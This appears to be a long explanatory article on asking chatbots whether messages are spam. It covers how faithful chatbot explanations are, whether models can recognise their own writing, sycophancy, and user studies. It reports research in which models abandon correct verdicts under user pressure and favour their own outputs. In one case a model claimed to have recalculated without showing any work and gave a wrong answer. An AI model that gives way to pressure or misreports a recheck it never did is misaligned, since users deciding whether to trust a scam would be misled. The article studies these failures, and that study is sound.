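They would rather treat a chatbot's reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate. For example, a remark about a strange link can lead someone to check the link, whether or not it produced the verdict. But the paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers would still need a way to tell which explanations are faithful.

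*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's explanation with its internal activity instead of editing the text. For example, to name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model may first have to identify Ingmar Bergman. If its explanation mentions Bergman, researchers can look for Bergman in its internal activity. When Gemma 2 27B's final answer was right, the method detected the person or thing named in the explanation 69% of the time. The other explanations were not necessarily false, since the method can miss things. A user of a commercial chatbot can't run this check.

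### Training a model to give its real reasons

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding a model directly for faithful explanations. They added a word or a hint to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. One question asked why Jordan had stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". They rewarded the model for mentioning the addition if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not.

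The researchers measured the correlation between what changed the models' answers and what their explanations mentioned. Before training, it was near zero for both small models. After training, the correlation for added words rose to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3 8B. For hints, such as a teacher's supposed opinion, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. It reports the same two figures to three decimal places for a different kind of training, so one pair may be a copying error.

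That other training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their answer. They became much better at this, but they often still wrote in their explanations that the word had made no difference, so detecting an influence and mentioning it in an explanation were evidently separate skills.

The rewards had limits too. Before training, the researchers listed the additions that mattered, and they did not update the list afterwards, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' answers changing to match the list. Explanations also became shorter. Training on added words helped Llama only slightly with hints, and training on hints did not help it with added words. So a chatbot trained to mention that a teacher's opinion influenced its answer might still not mention that a company's name did.

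Ordinary training may already help somewhat. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, and found that explanations generally became more useful for prediction during the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. This counts against Chacón Sartori's suggestion that training on what people like only makes explanations more convincing, but the evidence comes from one family of models.

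### A check you can run yourself

You can test a reason by removing the warning sign it cites and asking again. For example, the chatbot called the earlier PayPal message a scam because of its "urgent tone". To test that, you could change "your account will close tonight" to "your account is due for review" and leave everything else alone. Replacing the words works better than deleting them, because a gap in the sentence could itself look suspicious.

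You can paste each version into five new chats, so that no earlier verdict is in the prompt. Any memory feature should be off, and the question should be exactly the same every time.

If all five chats call the original a scam, you can count how many call the edited version legitimate. For each count, the table shows how often all the "legitimate" verdicts would fall on the edited version by chance if the edit made no difference.

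| "Legitimate" verdicts on the edited version | Chance of this split by luck |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 22% |
| 3 of 5 | 8% |
| 4 of 5 | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.4% |

Four or five changed verdicts are good evidence that the edit mattered. Two could easily be luck, and only more runs would settle it. A trivial edit, such as changing "Confirm your details here" to "Confirm your details below", is a useful check. If that also changes the verdict, the message is probably borderline, and the first result is weak evidence that urgency affected the verdict.

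A changed verdict supports the chatbot's reason but doesn't prove that the explanation is complete. The edit also removed the threat to close the account, which may have mattered more than the deadline. And urgency may have led to a "scam" verdict only when combined with PayPal's name, which the chatbot didn't mention.

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. The urgent tone may have had no influence, or the other warning signs may have been enough without it. Suppose a chatbot starts at −2 points and adds 2 for urgency, 3 for the link and 2 for PayPal's name. If the total is *t*, the probability of a "scam" verdict is 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). With these invented numbers, the results are:

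| Warning signs in the message | Total | Probability of "scam" |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, link and PayPal | 5 | 99% |
| Link and PayPal | 3 | 95% |
| Urgency and PayPal | 2 | 88% |
| PayPal only | 0 | 50% |

Removing the urgency from the full message lowers the probability by only 4 points, and there is still a 78% chance that all five chats would answer "scam". Yet urgency counts for as much as PayPal's name, and removing it after the link is gone lowers the probability by 38 points. A real chatbot doesn't add up points this neatly, and Bhan and colleagues note that after an edit, a model may base its new answer on a different part of the text.

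If the verdict doesn't change, the next step is to weaken the other warning signs and test the urgency again. In the earlier PayPal example, replacing the company's name brought the probability of "scam" close to 50%. Removing the deadline then lowered it by only a few more points, so urgency probably had little influence.

The same method can find causes that the chatbot left out. You can keep the urgent wording and change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the company's name. If most of the verdicts change, the name was one of the causes.

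## Can a chatbot tell whether it wrote a message itself?

Much of today's spam is machine-written, so someone who pastes a suspicious email into ChatGPT may wonder whether ChatGPT wrote it. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied emails collected by the security company Barracuda and estimated that language models had generated at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send money, the figure was 14%. Spammers seemed to use the models to polish their emails and to produce many versions of the same one.

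KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI* says the researchers assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often their detector wrongly flagged human writing as machine-written. A detector can be used this way to estimate the share of emails that are machine-written, even if it is unreliable on any one email. If it flagged 5% of the old emails and 50% of the new ones, most of the flagged new emails would probably be machine-written, but nobody could be sure which.

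Asking the chatbot directly seems simpler, since a human author can usually remember writing something.

### No record to search

The model doesn't change when it writes an email for someone, and it keeps no searchable list of what it has written for all its users. OpenAI's 2025 case study indicates that the company's investigators can examine what suspected scammers typed into ChatGPT, but asking ChatGPT "Did you write this?" doesn't start such a search. A memory feature may bring in details from the user's own earlier chats, but not from a stranger's.

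A model's only record of what it has written is normally the current conversation. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 25 open models use that record. They placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own earlier reply, as a user's message or as part of the standing instructions, then asked the model who had written it. Seven of the 25 recognised the text as theirs when it appeared as their own reply. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 77% when the text was in that position and at most 7% when it was in the others.

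The wording was identical each time, and the model didn't need to have written it. The models' answers depended on the label that the software attaches to each message. When the researchers altered the internal activity that marked a text as the model's own, the six models they tested this way largely stopped identifying the text as their own.

When someone pastes an email into a chatbot, it is labelled as part of the user's message, even if the model wrote it for a scammer the day before. The model can then judge who wrote the email only by its style, such as word choice, punctuation and structure. Style is a poor guide because different models learn from much the same text and write alike, and because people edit what chatbots give them.

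### The essays at Texas A&M University–Commerce

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce emailed his animal science students that he had pasted their final assignments into ChatGPT, which he said would tell him whether it had generated them. According to NBC 5, he tested each paper twice, and ChatGPT answered that it had written every one.

Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023) reported, based on an account from one student's partner, that some seniors who had already attended their graduation ceremony were temporarily denied their diplomas. Texas A&M University-Commerce disputed part of this. It said in a statement that nobody had failed the class or been barred from graduating, but that some students had received a temporary "X", meaning incomplete, while the instructor looked into their work.

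The university soon cleared several students. One student admitted using ChatGPT in the course. The university said several others had chosen to do a new writing assignment. The instructor later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

The student's admission doesn't show that ChatGPT could recognise its own work. A program that claimed to have written every essay would also be right about the ones it wrote. Testing each paper twice showed only that ChatGPT's answer was consistent. The instructor could have learned more by pasting in essays written before ChatGPT existed. If ChatGPT had claimed those too, its claims about his students' work would have been worthless.

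### What OpenAI tells users

For years, OpenAI's *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?* told users that ChatGPT has no "knowledge" of what it generated, and that its answers when asked whether it wrote something "are random and have no basis in fact". OpenAI had addressed the question by September 2023, when Business Today (2023) reported on its guidance for teachers.

By November 2026, that page's address led to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which has softer wording. There, OpenAI says that ChatGPT can't reliably determine whether it or any other AI wrote a text, that it may make up an answer, and that such answers "are not reliable evidence of authorship". The older phrase about random answers was still in OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* in September 2026. On the same page, OpenAI says that a detector it had tried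 to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated.

The newer wording is more accurate. In experiments, models' answers are often wrong but not random. Some models claim to have written nearly every text they are shown, and others almost none.

### Choosing between two texts

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an influential early test of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model read two summaries of a news article and tried to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary was by a person or one of the other two models, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%.

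Recognition was much worse when the models were given one summary and had to answer yes or no. GPT-4 hardly ever answered yes, even for its own summaries, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the original ChatGPT, so a similar tendency could explain the claims about the Texas essays. However, the reports don't identify the version the instructor used.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question on a larger scale. They tested 21 models on answers to 250 prompts, including requests for summaries, computer code and ordinary conversation. In the single-text test, they gave equal weight to a model's own texts and other models' texts, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The table shows estimated accuracy when the other text came from an equally capable model.

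| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Average of all models | 59.9% | 54.0% |

The researchers estimated these figures for equally capable models because models tend to claim as their own whichever text they think is better written. This tendency gives the right answer when the other text comes from a weaker model, and some models scored close to 100% in such cases, but they often did worse than chance against stronger models. When asked which of two texts was better instead of which was theirs, they gave much the same answers. If the tendency extends to email, a chatbot would be more likely to say it wrote a polished scam than a clumsy one, whoever wrote them.

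### Why one text is harder

Someone asking about a suspicious email has only one text, whereas in a two-way choice one text is always the model's own and the model only has to pick the likelier one. Suppose it gives its own text a 40% chance of being its own and the other text 20%. Given both, it picks correctly. But if it is given each text separately and answers yes only above 50%, it answers no both times, which is wrong for its own text.

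Even with the best possible cut-off, a single text is harder. If familiarity scores for a model's own texts and for other texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and the model is right in a share *p* of two-way choices, then its best accuracy on single texts is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A model that is right in 75% of two-way choices could reach about 68% on single texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 51.4%, so its cut-off was probably a long way from the best one. GPT-4.1 did better on single texts than on pairs, which this simple model can't explain.

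An accuracy of 54% on single texts is almost useless as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ChatGPT wrote an email, and it says yes to 54% of its own texts and 46% of others. A yes then raises the chance from 10% to about 11.5%. The same calculation with Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy of 61.5% gives about 15%. The researchers had also told the models that half the texts were their own, and an ordinary user can't give a chatbot that information.

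*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 10 models could recognize their own writing. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering no would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was lower, at 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words, even though the longer texts gave them more material to judge.

A model can have an accuracy under 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own texts. One that recognised 80% of its own texts and wrongly claimed 15% of the others would be 84.5% accurate. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 51%, but none of the ten models reached 30%.

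The models also strongly favored one answer or the other. GPT-5 almost never claimed to have written a text, and in one case its reasoning was that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, claimed nearly half of the texts. A user can therefore learn very little from a "no" from GPT-5, because it would probably have given the same answer about its own writing.

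The researchers also asked the models to pick each text's author from a list of all ten. The models were right about 10% or 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with a few famous names. Telling them that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

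#### Traces inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain more information about authorship than its answers do. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model's next-word predictions were less uncertain on its own text than on another model's. In a comparison of models of different sizes, the effect was almost absent in the smallest and strongest in the largest.

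When asked, the models could also report that somebody had inserted words into their reply, but they used a different internal mechanism for this. Information that affects how a model processes a text may therefore not affect its answer about who wrote it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) shows that a separate program can use such information, taken from a model's internal activity, to distinguish the model's own news summaries from summaries by people. A ChatGPT user can't run that program, and telling a model from a person is easier than telling one model from another.

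Chatbots can fail even at the easier task of telling AI writing from human writing if the text is disguised. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025), GPT-4, Claude and Gemini judged whether an AI had written answers to computing coursework. They recognised at least 92% of the undisguised AI answers, and GPT-4 and Gemini recognised all of their own. But GPT-4 recognised none of the 25 answers that Gemini wrote when told to disguise them. Scammers who tell ChatGPT to remove em dashes are trying the same kind of disguise.

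### Would a model go easy on its own spam?

A chatbot could favour its own writing without recognising it. Panickssery and colleagues found that each of the three models they tested preferred its own summaries more than the other models did. The better they trained models to recognise their own work, the stronger this preference became. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also favoured whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

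St. Amand and colleagues trained OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's texts as its own. When GPT-OSS then judged answers, it ranked Qwen's 1.14 places higher on average. Recognition training also made GPT-OSS and Qwen rank their own answers higher, but it made Llama 3.1 8B rank its own lower in most tests.

Much of the apparent favouritism is error. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer by mistake. To separate error from favouritism, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picked the replacement as often as its own answer, it wasn't favouring itself.

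On reading comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Some real bias remained, and Gemma 2 9B favoured itself by 22.9 percentage points in one test. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

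None of these experiments involved spam, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether a chatbot is more lenient towards spam it wrote itself. Preferring a summary is also different from trusting a message, since a model could rate an email as well written and still label it a scam.

The closest evidence comes from Hasan and colleagues' test with phishing emails that GPT-4o had rewritten. GPT-4o missed more of these emails than Grok did, but only a third as many as Claude. If it were much less likely to flag its own wording, it should have missed more than both. The comparison is weak because the three models also differ in how readily they flag any email, but it gives no sign of this bias.

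*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports that machine rewording of phishing messages noticeably lowered the accuracy of every detector tested, though language models held up better than traditional classifiers. Traditional classifiers don't write messages, so they can't have been favouring their own writing. The likelier cause is that rewording removes familiar signs of phishing. The loss can be small. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector that was trained only on older phishing and harmless emails but still achieved an F1 score of 91% on a dataset that included 333 machine-written phishing emails.

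### Machine-written messages and spam

Even if a chatbot could always tell whether a machine wrote a message, that wouldn't settle whether the message is spam. A clinic may use a chatbot to write a genuine appointment reminder, and a scammer may type a fake one by hand.

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, for example, the phishing and legitimate emails were all synthetic. A perfect detector of machine writing would label them all the same way, so it wouldn't help find the phishing.

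In real mail, machine writing could still be a clue if it were more common in spam than in legitimate messages. Suppose half the messages that people ask about are spam. If a share *a* of spam and a share *m* of legitimate messages are machine-written, the chance that a machine-written message is spam is

*a* / (*a* + *m*)

The table uses the Barracuda estimates for *a* (51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise) and four invented values of *m*. The last column assumes that the unwanted half is all business email compromise.

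| Legitimate messages that are machine-written | Chance that a machine-written message is spam | Chance that it is business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 58% |
| 30% | 63% | 32% |
| 51% | 50% | 22% |
| 70% | 42% | 17% |

As more companies write their email with chatbots, machine writing becomes a weaker sign of spam and could eventually become a slight sign that a message is legitimate. For business email compromise, it would already be evidence against fraud if more than 14% of legitimate messages were machine-written. Evidence that a person wrote an urgent payment request should therefore not reassure the employee who receives it.

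## How do the user and the chatbot sway each other?

Someone who gets a text about a missed parcel might paste it into ChatGPT and write "Classify this message as spam or legitimate" or "This is a scam, right?" The second prompt includes the user's opinion, which can change the verdict even though it adds no evidence about the message.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traced it to training, because the people who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer agreeable ones to correct ones. The moderators of one online forum warn new members that language models tend to agree with whatever they write.

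A chatbot's second opinion is less useful if the chatbot tends to agree with the user. Suppose half the messages a person asks about are scams, and the chatbot, when asked neutrally, answers "scam" for 90% of the scams and 10% of the genuine messages. Its "scam" verdict is then right 90% of the time. If adding "I think this is a scam" raises those rates to 97% and 30%, a "scam" verdict is right only 76% of the time (97 out of 127).

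The opposite opinion is more dangerous. If saying "I think this really is my bank" lowers the rates to 70% and 3%, then 24% of the messages the chatbot clears are scams, up from 10% when the person asks neutrally.

### Leading questions

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how the form of a question affects agreement in 106 models. The models had to answer yes or no to questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. On average, they answered yes to 48% of neutral questions such as "Is Willow the better choice?" They agreed with 41% of statements ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?"

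Newer models were especially resistant to "right?" Compared with the neutral question, it made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 percentage points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. But stating the same preference as "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user said "right?" and 48 points more often when the user said "I've settled on Willow".

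A recent model might be less likely to answer yes to "This is a scam, right?" than to "Is this a scam?", but more likely to answer yes if the user first writes "I've decided this is a scam." This is a guess based on questions about cats and job offers, which have no right answers. Parikh also couldn't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong answer to each question and varying how the user presented it. "I am very sure that the answer is X" swayed the models more than "I am not very sure", while claiming to be an expert made little difference. Parikh's finding that "maybe?" draws more agreement may not contradict this. A model can agree that Willow is "maybe" the better name without choosing it over Luna, but a factual question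 requires one answer.

The strongest wording Seo and colleagues tested was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. But the question asks what "we" think, so a model that repeats X has answered it correctly. "We think" had a much smaller effect when the prompt ended in "What do you think the answer is?", so the drop to 28% probably overstates how much the models deferred.

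Other research also suggests that asking is safer than asserting. *SWAY* (2026) reports that Dubois and colleagues found sycophancy was substantially higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that first-person wording increased it.

Some people include their opinion when they ask about phishing. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, collected 138 questions people asked a chatbot about emails. One participant wrote "I see it as a 'phishing' email", and another wrote that the email didn't seem suspicious. The researchers classed about nine in ten questions as objective. In pilot tests, they had noticed that overly agreeable models biased people's decisions, so they told the chatbot to analyse each email independently. Without that instruction, the chatbot could repeat a user's first guess, and the user could mistake this for independent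 confirmation.

### "Are you sure?"

A user can also push back after the chatbot has answered. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with ten models and seven classification tasks. After each answer, they sent one of five challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "I don't think so, are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

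Asking "Are you sure?" reversed 27% of the answers, and adding "I don't think so" raised that to 57%. GPT-4 reversed only 12.8% of its answers, far fewer than most of the other models.

GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, yet the challenges still lowered its accuracy, because 88.4% of its first answers were right. The shares of all its answers that changed were therefore

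0.884 × 10.4% ≈ 9.2% (right answers)

0.116 × 30.3% ≈ 3.5% (wrong answers)

so about 72% of its reversals abandoned a right answer. The more accurate a chatbot is to begin with, the more likely a reversal is to be harmful.

Sometimes most reversals are improvements. *PARROT* (2025) summarises SycEval, a 2025 test with mathematics and medical questions, in which models gave way to the user in about 58% of cases, mostly by changing a wrong answer to a right one. SycEval's figures also depend on whether the user names an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues added "I think the answer is X" to a challenge, three small models gave the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model and test. Some of that increase is to be expected, because a model that gives way without a suggested answer may have several others to choose from.

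A spam check usually has two possible verdicts, "spam" and "not spam". Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent commercial models on 240 short moral stories that also had two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable". After a model gave its verdict, the researchers either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the verdict without stating one, then asked again. They subtracted the reversals that occurred when they asked again without objecting. The table shows the remaining effect for four models, in percentage points.

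| Model | Fairly confident opposite opinion | Mild challenge with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini reversed many of its verdicts when the user stated an opinion but few when the user asked "Are you sure?", so asking that question alone could make it seem hard to sway. Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its verdict under either kind of pressure.

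The effect was strongest on stories that were borderline for a model. On ten such stories, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict 92 percentage points more often when the user gave the opposite opinion than when the question was simply asked again. Even on stories where the model had given the same verdict 21 times in a row, the effect was 17.5 points. A chatbot that gives the same verdict in several new chats may therefore still change it when the user disagrees.

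When Huang and Zhang asked models yes-or-no questions, pressure often made the models more likely to answer "no", however the question was phrased. If the same happens with spam, challenging a chatbot could make it more likely to clear a message when the user asks "Is this a scam?" and more likely to flag it when the user asks "Is this legitimate?"

#### Giving way and checking again

The moral stories had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected wrong answers much more often than it abandoned right ones. It usually redid the calculation, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer.

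Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion. In one case, it had correctly worked through 54 rounds of a calculation. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, but showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. Similarly, a chatbot could say it has "looked again" at an email without having rechecked it.

A model should still change its verdict when it gets new information. If a user replies "I haven't ordered anything", a parcel notice becomes more suspicious, but "I disagree" adds no evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes updating on evidence from giving way to disagreement, and mainly warns that discouraging a model from giving way can also make it worse at using real evidence.

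Larger models may be better at resisting pressure from the user but no better at correcting their own mistakes. In Seo and colleagues' tests, larger models adopted the user's wrong answers less often than smaller models did. But when a model's first answer was wrong and the user suggested another wrong one, larger models were no more likely to find the right answer. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also reports that larger models were less sycophantic over longer conversations, by up to 81% within a model family.

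### Describing a message instead of pasting it

Many ChatGPT users describe a suspicious message in their own words. One person might write "I got a fake text from my bank", while another who received the same text might write "My bank texted me about a payment I need to confirm." Each description already implies whether the text is genuine but leaves out its original wording, which the chatbot would need in order to disagree.

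Besides leaving out the link and the sender's address, people who describe a message may misremember its wording or omit details they don't recognise as warning signs. If they ask the chatbot to check again, it can only reread their description. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could correct its arithmetic because the original problem was still in the conversation.

Users can paste the message and also add facts it doesn't contain, such as that they have no account with that bank. None of these experiments compared pasted messages with descriptions, so they don't show how often a verdict would change.

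### Four emails, with and without a chatbot

The chatbot also influences the user. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) asked 295 people in the United States to judge the same four emails. A control group of 155 worked alone, and the other 140 had a chatbot beside the email. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the free version of ChatGPT.

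The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo beforehand and deliberately chosen two emails it classified correctly and two it got wrong.

| Email | GPT-3.5 Turbo's label in advance | People right without the chatbot | People right with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Netflix account notice | Spam | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Dubious offer of remote work | Legitimate (wrong) | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| Genuine Amazon payment request | Spam (wrong) | 28.2% | 19.4% |
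| Genuine story about a flooded bathroom | Legitimate | 58.5% | 62.2% |

The chatbot did not improve accuracy overall. The control group was right 72.5% of the time and the chatbot group 70.8%. The figures for the four emails average slightly less than these overall figures, and the paper doesn't explain why. If we treat all the answers as independent, the results are compatible with the chatbot doing anything from lowering accuracy by about 7 percentage points to raising it by about 3.

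Nearly everyone recognised the spam without help, so the chatbot could have improved accuracy only on the genuine emails. One of these, from Amazon, looked like phishing because it asked the customer to reply with the type of card and its last two digits. Most people in both groups misjudged it, and those with the chatbot did somewhat worse. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that wrong advice misled them.

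The experiment has a problem with the remote-work email, because the chatbot probably gave many users a different verdict from the one in the earlier test. It was supposed to get this email wrong, yet 96.8% of users correctly called the email spam and 88.6% agreed with the chatbot's answers. At least 85% must therefore have done both, which makes little sense if the chatbot had told them the email was legitimate.

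The study therefore can't show how often people accept bad advice about spam. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers avoided this problem by planting false information in a chatbot's replies, then checking how much of it people used in their final work.

The chatbot seemed to change what people paid attention to. When explaining their verdict on the fake Netflix email, 90% of the control group mentioned the sender and 76% the link. In the chatbot group, 45% mentioned the sender and 32% the link, while many more people mentioned the content. The two groups were equally accurate, but someone who has stopped checking the sender could miss a better-written fake.

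Chatbot users were also more likely to report learning something new (37% compared with 19%). Morales Flores and colleagues suspect that people were handing the task to the chatbot and mistaking familiar advice for new knowledge. One participant thanked the chatbot for "helping me confirm" an existing suspicion.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

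| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Even so, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident in wrong answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

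That doesn't make explanations harmful overall. They raised agreement by 11.0 points when Theta was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. If Theta is right in a share *q* of cases, the net change in people's accuracy is

11.0*q* − 4.6(1 − *q*)

percentage points, which is positive whenever *q* is above about 29%. Explanations from a fairly accurate chatbot would therefore help more people than they misled. But they would do so mainly by persuading people to agree, and they would make the chatbot's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

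Sources, by contrast, made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Some people rejected an answer after finding that a linked page contradicted it, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source.

People also agreed with only 70% of wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

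Tests with phishing emails are smaller. In Tariq and colleagues' study, 34 people each judged three emails without help and three with a chatbot running on Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. With the chatbot, recall (the share of phishing emails they caught) rose from 91% to 94%, a difference of only one or two emails, and precision (the share of emails they flagged that were phishing) rose from 73% to 77%. People corrected 14 mistakes after the chatbot advised them correctly, ignored its correct advice 8 times, and adopted 3 mistakes from it.

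Nearly all of the chatbot's replies pointed to specific parts of the email. The odds that people followed its advice were almost five times as high when it stated the advice definitively. A firm tone could mislead people on the messages where they most need to be careful, because the chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The most favourable result comes from *PiMRef* (2025), which studied a specialised phishing detector rather than a general chatbot. Twenty volunteers judged ten real emails, and those who saw the detector's explanations were significantly more accurate. However, the volunteers had computing backgrounds and were younger than most people. Morales Flores and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations of a spam classifier's decisions didn't improve accuracy and seemed to make people follow its mistakes more often.

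### Do people reach their own decision?

OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs told News 5 Cleveland that ChatGPT helps people "make their own informed decision" by pointing out signs that something may be wrong and advising them how to proceed safely. This is a reasonable aim, because a user who learns that the sender's domain doesn't belong to the bank can check that fact and may recognise the same trick next time.

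The trials give this argument only limited support. In Morales Flores and colleagues' study, 138 of the 140 people with a chatbot asked it to classify every email, and the signals it pointed out did not make them more accurate. Kim and colleagues' results show why agreement is a poor measure of an informed decision. If participants had been weighing the evidence, they should have become better at rejecting wrong answers, but explanations alone made them slightly worse at it.

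Advice that leads people to outside evidence fits Stubbs's description better. A scam and a genuine fraud alert can both sound urgent, so checking the tone doesn't help much in telling them apart. Advice to call the number on their bank card gives users a way to discover that the chatbot is wrong. A fair test of OpenAI's claim would give some people only a verdict, some only a list of signals, and some both. It would also include cases where the chatbot was known to be wrong.

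### The pause before a click

Asking a chatbot could protect people even if its answer didn't help, because they would have to stop before clicking or paying. News 5 Cleveland advises readers to take a minute when something feels wrong, and Digital Trends suggests that asking AI could help people slow down. Neither gives a measurement of the benefit.

Making people pause could plausibly help them judge spam. Morales Flores and colleagues cite a study in which limiting the time people had to judge spam cut their accuracy to nearly 50%. But removing a time limit is different from making someone pause, and people who take longer don't always judge better. In the *PiMRef* study, the less accurate group took about 13.5 seconds longer per email.

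None of the chatbot trials above separates the benefit of pausing to think from the benefit of the advice. Morales Flores and colleagues told both groups to judge each email and gave them up to five minutes to do it, so the control group had also stopped to think. In daily life, opening ChatGPT may make someone stop when they otherwise wouldn't, a benefit the study could have missed.

It also recorded only how people labelled the emails. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on machine-written phishing, points out that many user studies share this limitation and don't show whether people avoid doing what the attacker wants. To measure the effect of the pause itself, researchers could count how many people click the link in three groups: those who ask a chatbot, those who wait just as long without one, and those who can respond immediately.
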